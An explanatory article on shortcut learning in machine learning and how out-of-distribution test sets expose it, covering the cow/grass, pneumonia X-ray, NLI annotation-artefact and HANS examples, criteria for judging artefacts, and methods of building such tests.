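# Out-of-distribution test sets as a defence against shortcut learning, and how they come to be gamed

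## Why a test drawn from the training data cannot detect shortcuts

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets its answers right by relying on a pattern that happens to accompany them in its training data, without learning the task its designers had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many known failures under this name. In one example, a model meant to recognise cows has in effect learned to recognise grass, since most photographs of cows have grass in them, and it fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. A *shortcut* is a rule of this kind, which works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. The *intended solution* is the way of solving the task that the designers want to measure.

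Out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets defend against shortcuts by changing or removing the suspect pattern, so that a model that depends on it fails visibly. However, people who know how such a test works can raise their models' scores without giving the models the ability it should measure. The need for these tests comes from the way models are ordinarily tested.

### The random split

Supervised learning starts with a pool of examples, each pairing an input with its right answer. The developers set aside part of the pool, normally chosen at random, as the test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters on the rest, the training set, until the model's answers mostly match the right ones. A high score on the training set proves little, because the model may have memorised those examples, so the developers then score it on the test set. When the split is random, the training and test examples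 are "independent and identically distributed", so this is usually called an "i.i.d. test". A plainer term is *random-split test*.

Most projects also need a third portion of the data, called a *validation set*. Developers have to decide how long to train, how large to make the model and which settings to use, and if they base these decisions on test scores, the test set becomes part of the training. The University of Cambridge's course notes *Dataset splitting* describe a researcher whose method gets 64% on 100 test items, where an existing method gets 68%, and who then thinks of a setting to change. The gap is only four items, so trying enough settings may close it by luck alone. To prevent this, developers can tune and choose between models on the validation set, which is kept out of training, and save the test set for the final measurement, ideally using it only once.

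A *benchmark* is a dataset and scoring rule that many groups share to compare their systems. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

Testing on randomly held-out data is good at catching memorisation, but it cannot catch a shortcut. For example, a pool of 10,000 photographs might be half cows and half camels, with 90% of the cows and none of the camels standing on grass. A random test set of 1,000 photographs would show about 500 cows, about 450 of them on grass. The rule "grass means cow" would therefore be right about 95% of the time on both the training set and the test set, and the test score would not distinguish it from a rule that looks at the animal.

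The general statement is short. Write X for the input and Y for the right answer. A random split assigns each example to training or test without regard to either, so

P(X, Y | training) = P(X, Y | test).

When a dataset is split at random, any pattern that correlates with the right answer in the training set correlates with it equally strongly in the test set, apart from sampling noise. This includes patterns nobody has thought of. Teney and colleagues (2020) warn in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that spurious correlations appear on both sides of such a split. Collecting more data of the same sort only reduces the noise, which makes the two sets more alike. A validation set drawn from the same data cannot detect shortcuts either.

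### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a toy dataset of 4,000 images, each 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this dataset. One uses shape, as a person would. Another counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. A third uses only the object's location. All three classify every training image correctly, and they would do the same on a random-split test, because the test images would have objects of the same sizes in the same places.

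The researchers then trained a plain fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images. When they tested it on 2,000 images in which either object could appear anywhere, accuracy fell to 51.0%. This is about what a rule based on location would score, because a star placed at random lands in a "star" quarter about half the time.

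A second network did far better, scoring 100% on both the training images and the moved ones. It was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters to every part of the image, and its last stage averaged their output over all positions, which left it hardly any way to use location. Both networks were trained on the same data, so whether a model takes a shortcut evidently depends on its design as well as on the dataset.

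The second 100% does not show that the convolutional network recognises shapes, because the moved stars are still bigger than the moved moons. A network that counts white pixels would also have scored 100%. Moving the objects exposes reliance on location, but exposing reliance on size requires a test in which the objects' size does not depend on their shape.

Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules into four classes, each inside the one before:

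1. All possible rules, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel.
2. Rules that solve the training data. Some of these fail on new images of the same kind, which is the familiar problem of overfitting.
3. Rules that also solve the random-split test. Shape, size and location all belong here.
4. The intended solution, which goes on working when the test differs systematically from the training data.

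A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data and passes a random-split test but is not the intended rule. Training accuracy shows which rules fit the training data, and a random-split test shows which of those also work on held-out examples. Distinguishing shortcuts from the intended rule requires changing the data. People also have to decide which rule they intended, because the training images don't determine it.

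### Pneumonia and second sentences

The same thing happens with medical data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without; guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

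Much of the difference came from unequal rates of pneumonia. It was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking the images by hospital system alone scored 0.861 on the combined test. Knowing the hospital system doesn't help rank images from the same system, and on those the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify hospitals, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Accounts of this case, including that of Geirhos and colleagues, tend to attribute this result to the pneumonia model. The result shows that the images contain enough information to identify the hospital, in part through a metal token that technicians lay on the patient. The evidence that pneumonia models use this information comes from another experiment, in which the researchers drew groups of 20,000 patients that differed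 only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospital systems. When 5% of patients in each system had pneumonia, the resulting model scored 0.739 on held-out images from the two systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the model trained on that group scored 0.899 on held-out images and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its scores are rough, but they show no sign of a gain to match the 0.16 rise on held-out images. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* similarly reports that its models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems.

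The other case is natural language inference, the task of judging whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build two large datasets for it, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and had them write three more, one of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave only the second sentence to an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as little more than a bag of words. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, where always giving the most frequent answer is right 34.3% of the time, even though the second sentence alone should reveal little about the answer. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most frequent answer.

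In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check with a neural network. Its accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI's development data. Across the ten datasets they tested, the model that saw only the second sentence did better than always guessing the most frequent answer on six and no better on the other four, so the problem is common but not inevitable.

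The clues come from the habits of crowd workers writing many sentences in a hurry. To contradict a sentence, they often used "nobody" or "not", or said that the people in it were asleep. To write one that followed from it, they made the details vaguer. The guidelines may have encouraged this, since their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors". Such features are called *artefacts* because they correlate with the right answer only as a result of how people made the dataset. The designers consider them irrelevant to the task, though which features count as artefacts is open to dispute.

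A model that reads both sentences may not use the clues that a second-sentence classifier can use. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues scored three strong models that read both sentences, separating the items that the second-sentence classifier had got right from those it had got wrong. The best model scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the items the classifier had got right and 72.7% on those it had got wrong. Some of that drop may be due to items that are harder for other reasons, but it is consistent with heavy reliance on the artefacts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that second-sentence classifiers also do well on datasets written by large language models.

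### Tests that differ from the training data

An *OOD test* is a test set whose inputs, or pairing of inputs and answers, differ systematically from those of a given training set. P(X, Y) therefore differs between the two sides of the equation above. Teney and colleagues add that the difference should lie in features irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph.

A test set is OOD only relative to a particular training set, so calling it OOD without naming that training set is incomplete. The images with stars and moons in any position are OOD for a network trained only on the 4,000 originals. For a second network trained on objects scattered over the whole canvas, the same images would be a random-split test. Likewise, the Indiana X-rays were OOD because the training data included no X-rays from Indiana.

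Deciding whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) takes some work for current models, because they learn in several stages from different bodies of data, and outsiders often see only part of those data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, defines an input as OOD for a particular stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. The same input may be familiar from another stage. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, estimates with 95% confidence that its material overlaps by at most 5% with the training corpora of at least 90% of open-source models.

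A test set that differs from the training data also cannot detect a shortcut if the shortcut still works on it. One of MultiNLI's two test sets consists of out-of-domain text, yet the second-sentence classifier lost only 1.6 points on it, because the crowd workers kept the same habits when the subject matter changed.

In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues proposed that OOD tests should become "the rule rather than the exception", and hoped that one sufficiently simple procedure might replace the random split as the standard way to benchmark models. They set conditions for a good OOD test and expected that tests would have to change as models improved. They argued partly from incentives, comparing a model that relies on shortcuts to a student who memorises the textbook and does well in multiple-choice exams. The student has no reason to study differently while his grades stay good, but essay questions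 would give him one.

That argument depends on people adapting to the test, and they do. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on beating the best score on a relevant benchmark. Once an OOD test is that benchmark, researchers study how it was built, keep the methods that score well on it and drop the rest. Hardt notes the general complaint that benchmarks invite gaming, in which scores rise, deliberately or not, without a matching gain in the ability the test should measure. This has happened with OOD tests too. In May 2020, Teney and colleagues found that most of the published methods for the standard OOD benchmark for answering questions about images relied on knowing how its designers had constructed the shift.

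## When a feature counts as an artefact

An OOD test changes a feature that its designers consider irrelevant to the task. Designers who move cows from grass to beaches, for example, assume that grass has no bearing on whether an animal is a cow. If the assumption is wrong, the test penalises models for using good evidence. Researchers have no agreed way to decide which features are irrelevant. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) raises a similar problem with "spurious correlation", the usual term for a pattern that predicts the answer for the wrong reasons.

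Researchers have proposed several criteria for artefacts, and some familiar examples meet only some of them: the grass behind a cow, the surface texture of an animal, the word "not" in a natural language inference item, and the metal token on a hospital's X-rays.

### What the designers intended

Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people often have clear expectations. On this view, a feature is an artefact if the designers did not want models to rely on it.

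One of their anecdotes shows why this kind of judgement is hard to avoid. Rats in a maze seemed to be telling similar colours apart, a surprise given their very poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the ability disappeared. Smell was a good way to get through the maze, and it was a problem only because the experimenters wanted to measure colour vision.

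Grass and the hospital token are easy cases by this criterion, since nobody building a cow recogniser or a pneumonia detector wants it to use them. The word "not" is fairly easy too, because the designers wanted models to compare two sentences rather than spot one word in the second.

It is harder to say whether texture is an artefact. When Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, people see a cat, but standard networks classify it as an elephant. Texture is still part of what an animal looks like, and they count it among the attributes that define an object. They criticise the networks for defining objects by texture alone and ignoring shape. A test that sets texture against shape therefore measures how a model weighs two relevant features, not whether it uses an irrelevant one.

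The designers' judgement has two weaknesses as a criterion. First, people mostly can't write down the intended solution to a complex task, which is why they use machine learning. They may therefore find out what they intended only when a model does something they dislike. Second, the human way of doing a task isn't always the best. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine we may want a system to do better than people, and such a system might have to use signs that doctors overlook.

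### Whether changing the feature changes the answer

Another criterion is causal. It treats a feature as irrelevant if changing it, and nothing else, would leave the right answer the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a requirement on models. Let Z be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

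f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review should not change the sentiment that the model predicts.

A property that has no effect on the answer can still predict it, and Veitch and colleagues describe two ways this happens. One is *confounding*, where something else influences both. Suppose people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and people who buy books are more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Cheerful reviews will then get more helpfulness votes, even if cheerfulness doesn't make a review more helpful. The other is *selection*. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror films in the dataset will have unusually high ratings.

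The hospital token is a case of confounding, because the hospital system determines both which token appears on the X-ray and how common pneumonia is among the patients. Removing the token from the image would not change whether the patient has pneumonia. Similarly, changing the background to a beach would not change whether the animal is a cow. The token and the background are therefore both artefacts by the causal criterion, as the designers also judged them to be.

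The criterion works less well when a property affects the answer indirectly. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst has to judge whether such a dependency is spurious for their particular application. They prove that an invariant model ignores the part of the input that carries this kind of influence, even when using that part would improve predictions in every domain. Similarly, a model that ignored texture would discard evidence that is useful almost wherever people photograph animals.

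The word "not" is the most awkward case because it is plainly relevant to the label. If the first sentence is "A dog is running" and the second is "The dog is not running", deleting "not" changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, on which the label does depend, are the more common kind in language tasks, and that requiring invariance to them is a mistake.

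Veitch and colleagues use negation in MultiNLI as one of their test cases, because the crowd workers were given a label and wrote each sentence to fit it. They treat the writer's decision to use negation as the possible artefact, and use the presence of words from a short list as a proxy for that decision. Their training method penalises the model if, among items with the same right answer, its predictions are distributed differently depending on whether a negation word is present. This does not make the model ignore "not". The method greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and negation, and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. It is an approximation, since nobody can observe what the same worker would have written without deciding to use negation.

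This suggests that the artefact is the unusually strong association between "not" and contradiction in this dataset, rather than the word itself. A good test would break that association without changing how the word affects meaning.

### Whether any single word may predict the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a much stricter rule for language. They define a *competency problem* as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, carries any information about the label. With two possible labels, this means

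P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ,

where a feature is typically the presence of a particular word. They argue that understanding language is a task of this kind, because the meaning of a sentence comes from how its words combine. It follows that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

A correlation can count as an artefact even if most people would consider it reasonable. A film review containing the word "amazing" is more likely to be positive than negative. Gardner and colleagues accept that someone who wants to classify reviews accurately should use this fact. But a test of whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment has to control for it, because the word can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences.

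They also explain why such correlations are so common. Imagine that a person creating a dataset draws examples from a perfectly balanced source, but whenever a particular word appears with a negative label, rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with the word that survive, the proportion with a positive label is

1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.1, the proportion is about 52.6%. With 100 examples, the excess over 50% is only about half a standard error, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 10,000 examples, it is more than five standard errors. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier for researchers and models to detect but does not reduce it.

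Using a statistical test based on this idea, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of suspicious words in SNLI, including "there" and "near" for entailment. They then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. On average, it assigned 14.7 percentage points more probability to entailment for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. They acknowledge that this result may not reflect how the model treats these words in a sentence, because one-word inputs are so unnatural.

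Eisenstein's reply, *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), objected that the rule treats very different correlations as the same. In the sentence "The pizza was amazing", for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

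Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show how hard the rule is to satisfy. To put numbers on the example, suppose 90% of positive reviews say "was delicious" and 10% say "wasn't disappointing", while 90% of negative reviews say "was disappointing" and 10% say "wasn't delicious". Negation doesn't predict the label, because it appears in 10% of reviews of either kind. But "delicious" predicts it very well, because it appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. Both are uninformative only if half the reviews of each kind use negation. Real reviews don't use negation that often, and a realistic grammar would have to meet many more such conditions.

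Even in the perfectly balanced dataset, changing either "wasn't" or "delicious" would reverse the sentiment. A word can therefore affect the answer without predicting it, and the reverse can be true of "pizza". Neither criterion makes negation more suspect than adjectives, although negation words in inference datasets were one of the main things that drew researchers to the subject. Eisenstein concludes that no one can meaningfully define spuriousness without knowledge of the particular task.

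Gardner and colleagues nearly concede this. They applied their test to deciding whether a phrase belongs to a verb or to a noun, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The pair "have" and "of" predicted the answer almost perfectly, but they said in a footnote that it was not an artefact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or odd constructions. They relied on their knowledge of English to make that exception. In another footnote they admitted that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. The choice would be even more arbitrary for photographs, because a feature such as grass doesn't correspond to a single pixel or to anything like a word.

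Their statistical test is still a good way to find possible artefacts, but that doesn't justify removing every correlation it finds. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* argues that balancing a dataset too little leaves spurious correlations in it, while balancing it too much discards meaningful information.

### Whether the pattern holds where the system is used

A more practical criterion is stability. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature adds information about the answer during training,

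P(Y | core, spurious) ≠ P(Y | core),

but during deployment the two sides are equal, so it adds nothing. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) describes a related principle, that a model should learn only the relationships that hold in all of its training environments, such as news, encyclopaedias and film subtitles.

A relationship can be stable without being causal, though people often equate stability with causation on the grounds that causal relationships are the most likely to last. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon explains both, so changing the tide would not affect the light, but the correlation is dependable and may be useful.

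The source of a correlation gives some indication of whether it will hold outside the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates correlations that exist in the world, such as that between waterbirds and water, from those that data collection introduces, such as a signature that appears on the pictures of one kind of bird. Water will often still help a model identify waterbirds in other datasets, but the signature is unlikely to help.

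*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) says that the association between negation and contradiction appears in crowdsourced training data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions. The association is therefore an artefact by the stability criterion, however relevant the word "not" may be to the meaning of a sentence. Texture is a fairly stable cue for identifying animals in photographs, but it doesn't help with line drawings.

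The hospital token shows that a feature can be a stable predictor and still be an artefact. Suppose a hospital group uses a pneumonia detector only in the two systems that supplied its training data, and the rates of pneumonia there never change. The token would keep predicting pneumonia, but only because it identifies the hospital system. A doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where her patients are, and the token doesn't help her work out which of them are ill.

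### Patterns that people cannot see

In the cases so far, people could look at the feature and form an opinion about it, but networks also use some features that people can't see. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a model gives a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these errors come from patterns in the data that really do predict the answer. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as flaws in the models.

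"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, and f scaled to have a mean of zero, the feature is *useful* if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is *robust* if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst small change allowed to each input. A *useful non-robust feature* predicts the label on ordinary inputs but stops predicting it after such changes.

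To show that these features exist, they used an ordinary image classifier to build a new training set. For example, they took a picture of a dog, altered it imperceptibly until the classifier classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so nearly every image looked mislabelled to a person. Then they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with the correct labels.

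When the researchers chose the false labels at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with normal training scored 95.3%, and guessing would score 10%. On a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, the new network scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

This version has a possible flaw. The small alterations might add faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ears, and the new network might learn from those. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this can happen, but they point to another version of the experiment that rules it out as an explanation. In that version, all images in a class received the same false label, so that all dogs became "cats", for example. A network that learned from the visible features would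 call real dogs cats. The new networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so they must have learned something from the invisible patterns.

Engstrom and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example arises this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that exploit quirks of one model "adversarial bugs". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the invisible patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose.

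The experiment shows only that the invisible patterns predict the answer within one dataset, because the normal test images come from the same dataset as the original training images. A shortcut can do that too, so the result doesn't settle whether the patterns are artefacts. In a reply to a critic, Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a moderately accurate model that might call any green picture a frog. They explain that a new network trained on its answers would learn the same rule and do better than chance on the test set. The green background is useful in their sense, and it is the same kind of feature as the grass behind the cow.

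*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same method to medical data, where the question has practical consequences. A pattern that is invisible to radiologists might be an early sign of disease or a trace of the machine that took the image. Either could predict the label equally well on a random-split test.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "human" phenomenon because training a network only for accuracy does not favour ears and tails over any other predictive pattern. People who want the network to favour ears and tails have to build that preference into the training.

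The philosophy of science offers a position between treating these patterns as real signal and dismissing them as noise. Scientists have long used "artefact" for a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between the world and an instrument or processing method. The Doppler effect is an example. It might mislead a naive listener into thinking that a passing train's horn itself drops in pitch, but weather forecasters use it to measure how fast a storm is moving. Similarly, when engineers represent a sudden jump in a signal as a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots at the jump. In a heart recording, the overshoot could help someone time the beats but mislead someone who needed the exact voltage to set a pacemaker.

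On this account, an artefact can be misleading, useful or both, depending on what people use it for and whether they understand where it came from. The hospital token, for example, is excellent evidence of where an X-ray was taken but poor evidence about the patient's lungs. An invisible pattern that predicts the label deserves suspicion until someone has explained it, but being invisible does not make it an artefact.

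### If cows were always on grass

Suppose a system must tell cows from camels, and everywhere it will ever be used, every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. Is grass still a shortcut?

Both halves of the assumption are necessary. If some camels stood on grass, the rule "grass means cow" would make mistakes even if every cow stood on grass. When both hold, the rule is always right. By the stability criterion it is not a shortcut, and it is good enough for a farmer who only wants to sort the photographs.

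Grass is still irrelevant by the causal criterion, because a cow moved onto sand would still be a cow, even if nobody is going to move one. Someone who claims that the system recognises cows is claiming that it would recognise one on sand. Testing it with cows on sand is a fair way to check that claim, even if the pictures are unlike anything the farmer will see. Gardner and colleagues distinguish between building a system and testing an ability, and the same distinction applies here. Grass is an acceptable cue for sorting this farmer's photographs, but it is a shortcut when the aim is to measure whether a model can recognise cows.

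Using grass as evidence of a cow isn't a fault in itself. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that removing the surroundings affects people much less than it affects networks. A good system could use the grass when the animal is blurred and still recognise a clearly visible cow on a beach.

A developer also could not normally know that the assumption is true, because it is a prediction about every future use of the system. The farmer may, for example, buy a field with a sandy corner.

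### What a designer needs to state

Whether a feature counts as an artefact therefore depends on the task and the conditions. The designer first needs to say whether the test is meant to measure an ability or to predict how well a system will work in a specified use. Relying on grass or "amazing" may be acceptable when the aim is to predict performance in that use, but not when it is to measure an ability.

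The designer also needs to name the association that the test breaks and the training data in which it occurs. For example, "in MultiNLI, negation words accompany contradictions more often than the meanings of the sentences require" is better than "negation words are artefacts", which is too vague and, taken literally, false. From the precise statement, the test's builders can see that they should balance negation across the labels and keep the negation words in the sentences.

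The next question is what the right answer is after the change, and who decides it. Anyone can decide it for a cow on a beach, but the answer for a cat with an elephant's skin relies on a human preference for shape, which the designer should state. Sometimes there is no right answer. Geirhos and colleagues point out that testing a model on white noise after training it on photographs would technically be an OOD test, but one without an intended solution.

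Finally, the designer has to state the range of conditions in which the model should keep working, and why the association might fail somewhere in that range. For the hospital token, the range could be all hospitals, since tokens and pneumonia rates differ between hospital systems. It could also be the patients within a single hospital, who all have the same token, so a model that depends on it cannot tell which of them have pneumonia.

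## How tests are built to change a suspect feature

A designer who has identified the association to break can break it in several ways. These methods differ in what else they change, which affects how much the designer can learn when a model fails.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A model that looks only at the background answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, and on a random split it is right 95% of the time. A designer can change the test photographs in three simple ways, each of which leaves the animal and the right answer alone:

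- Remove the background, by cutting out each animal and placing it on plain grey. The model has nothing to go on and can only guess, so it scores 50%.
- Randomise the background, by tossing a coin to decide whether each animal stands on grass or sand. The background no longer predicts the animal, and the model again scores 50%.
- Swap the backgrounds, so that grass becomes sand and sand becomes grass. Only 5% of the cows now stand on grass and 5% of the camels on sand, so the model scores 5%.

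Many models use more than one cue. A model might recognise the animal itself in 60% of the photographs, whatever the background, and rely on the background in the other 40%. If the background points to the right answer in a proportion p of the photographs, this model scores 0.6 + 0.4p.

| Model | Random split | Removed | Randomised | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
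| Uses the animal in 60% of photographs, the background in the rest | 98% | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Uses only the animal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mixed model scores better than chance even on the swapped photographs, although it depends on the background for 40% of photographs. Its drop between the random split and the swapped test shows this dependence more clearly than its score does. It loses 36 points, which is 40% of the 90 points the background-only model loses.

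### Removing, randomising and reversing

Removing the suspect feature may produce an input that is itself unfamiliar to the model. A model that fails when a grassy background is replaced with plain grey may have relied on the grass, or it may cope badly with cut-outs because no training photograph had a plain grey background.

Designers can also remove the evidence that the task requires and leave the suspect feature in place. A high score is then a bad sign, as it was when classifiers saw only the second sentence of each inference item. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from such items. On MultiNLI, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the dataset (trained further on it after general training on text) kept 72% of its above-chance performance, while GPT-4o kept 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. The systems were not all scored the same way, and their order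 was different on RTE, a smaller inference dataset, where RoBERTa kept 19% and GPT-4o 48%.

The same experiment shows how strange input can distort a result. With the nouns removed, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the MultiNLI items, up from 38%. Correcting for this shift towards one answer reduced its drop in accuracy from 28.2 points to 20.9, so the shift accounted for about a quarter of the apparent loss.

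Randomising the background makes a failure easier to attribute to the association between animal and background, because grass and sand are both familiar from training and only their pairing with the animal has changed. However, half the photographs keep their usual pairing, so the average understates the drop in accuracy. Reporting the two halves separately is better, since a model that uses only the background would score 100% on the usual pairings and 0% on the changed ones.

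Reversing the link shows most clearly whether a model relies on the suspect feature. Random guessing would score about 50%, so difficulty alone can't easily explain a score of 5%. But the suspect feature still predicts the answer, only backwards, so someone who knew about the swap could score 95% with the rule "grass means camel". This matters for VQA-CP, a benchmark that reverses such links in questions about images.

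### HANS

Nobody can swap the background of a sentence, but researchers can write sentences for which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for natural language inference. Their test, HANS, targets three rules that a model might learn from MultiNLI:

1. Lexical overlap: a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor".
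2. Subsequence: a sentence entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced".
3. Constituent: a sentence entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one before it, and all three conclusions are wrong. MultiNLI gives a model little reason to avoid these rules. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could classify those correctly with another shortcut, such as predicting contradiction whenever the second sentence drops a negation.

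To build HANS, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template, or 30,000 pairs. In every pair, all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The right answer is "entailment" for exactly half the pairs, so word overlap does not help predict it.

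They also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a sentence for being absurd, like one in which a book reads a student. To avoid testing models on unfamiliar uses of verbs, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in the grammatical patterns that the templates need.

McCoy and colleagues then tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, a language model that had learned from a large body of text before its training on inference. It scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. Its accuracy on HANS was:

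| Rule | Where the rule is right | Where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

Taken separately, these six figures show a model that nearly always answers "entailment", though their average of 55% looks like guessing. The other three models scored 11% or less wherever a rule was wrong.

BERT failed unevenly, scoring 0% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", but 50% on clauses that follow words such as "if" and "unless". Earlier work had found that BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore thought that BERT probably had the necessary information but had not learned from MultiNLI how it bears on inference.

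Crowd workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in other research, while three trained linguists scored 97% on HANS. The crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcuts HANS tests for probably do not explain their mistakes.

When the researchers added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT's accuracy rounded to 100% in all six cells. They then retrained BERT with some templates left out and got mixed results. For example, it scored 0% on passive sentences that entail their active versions, probably because the only passives left in the added data were ones that don't entail them. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, the added data raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

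Later models trained in the same way still fail on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a standard BERT scores 84.6% on MultiNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) labelled 94.7% of HANS items "entailment", which caps their accuracy at about 55%.

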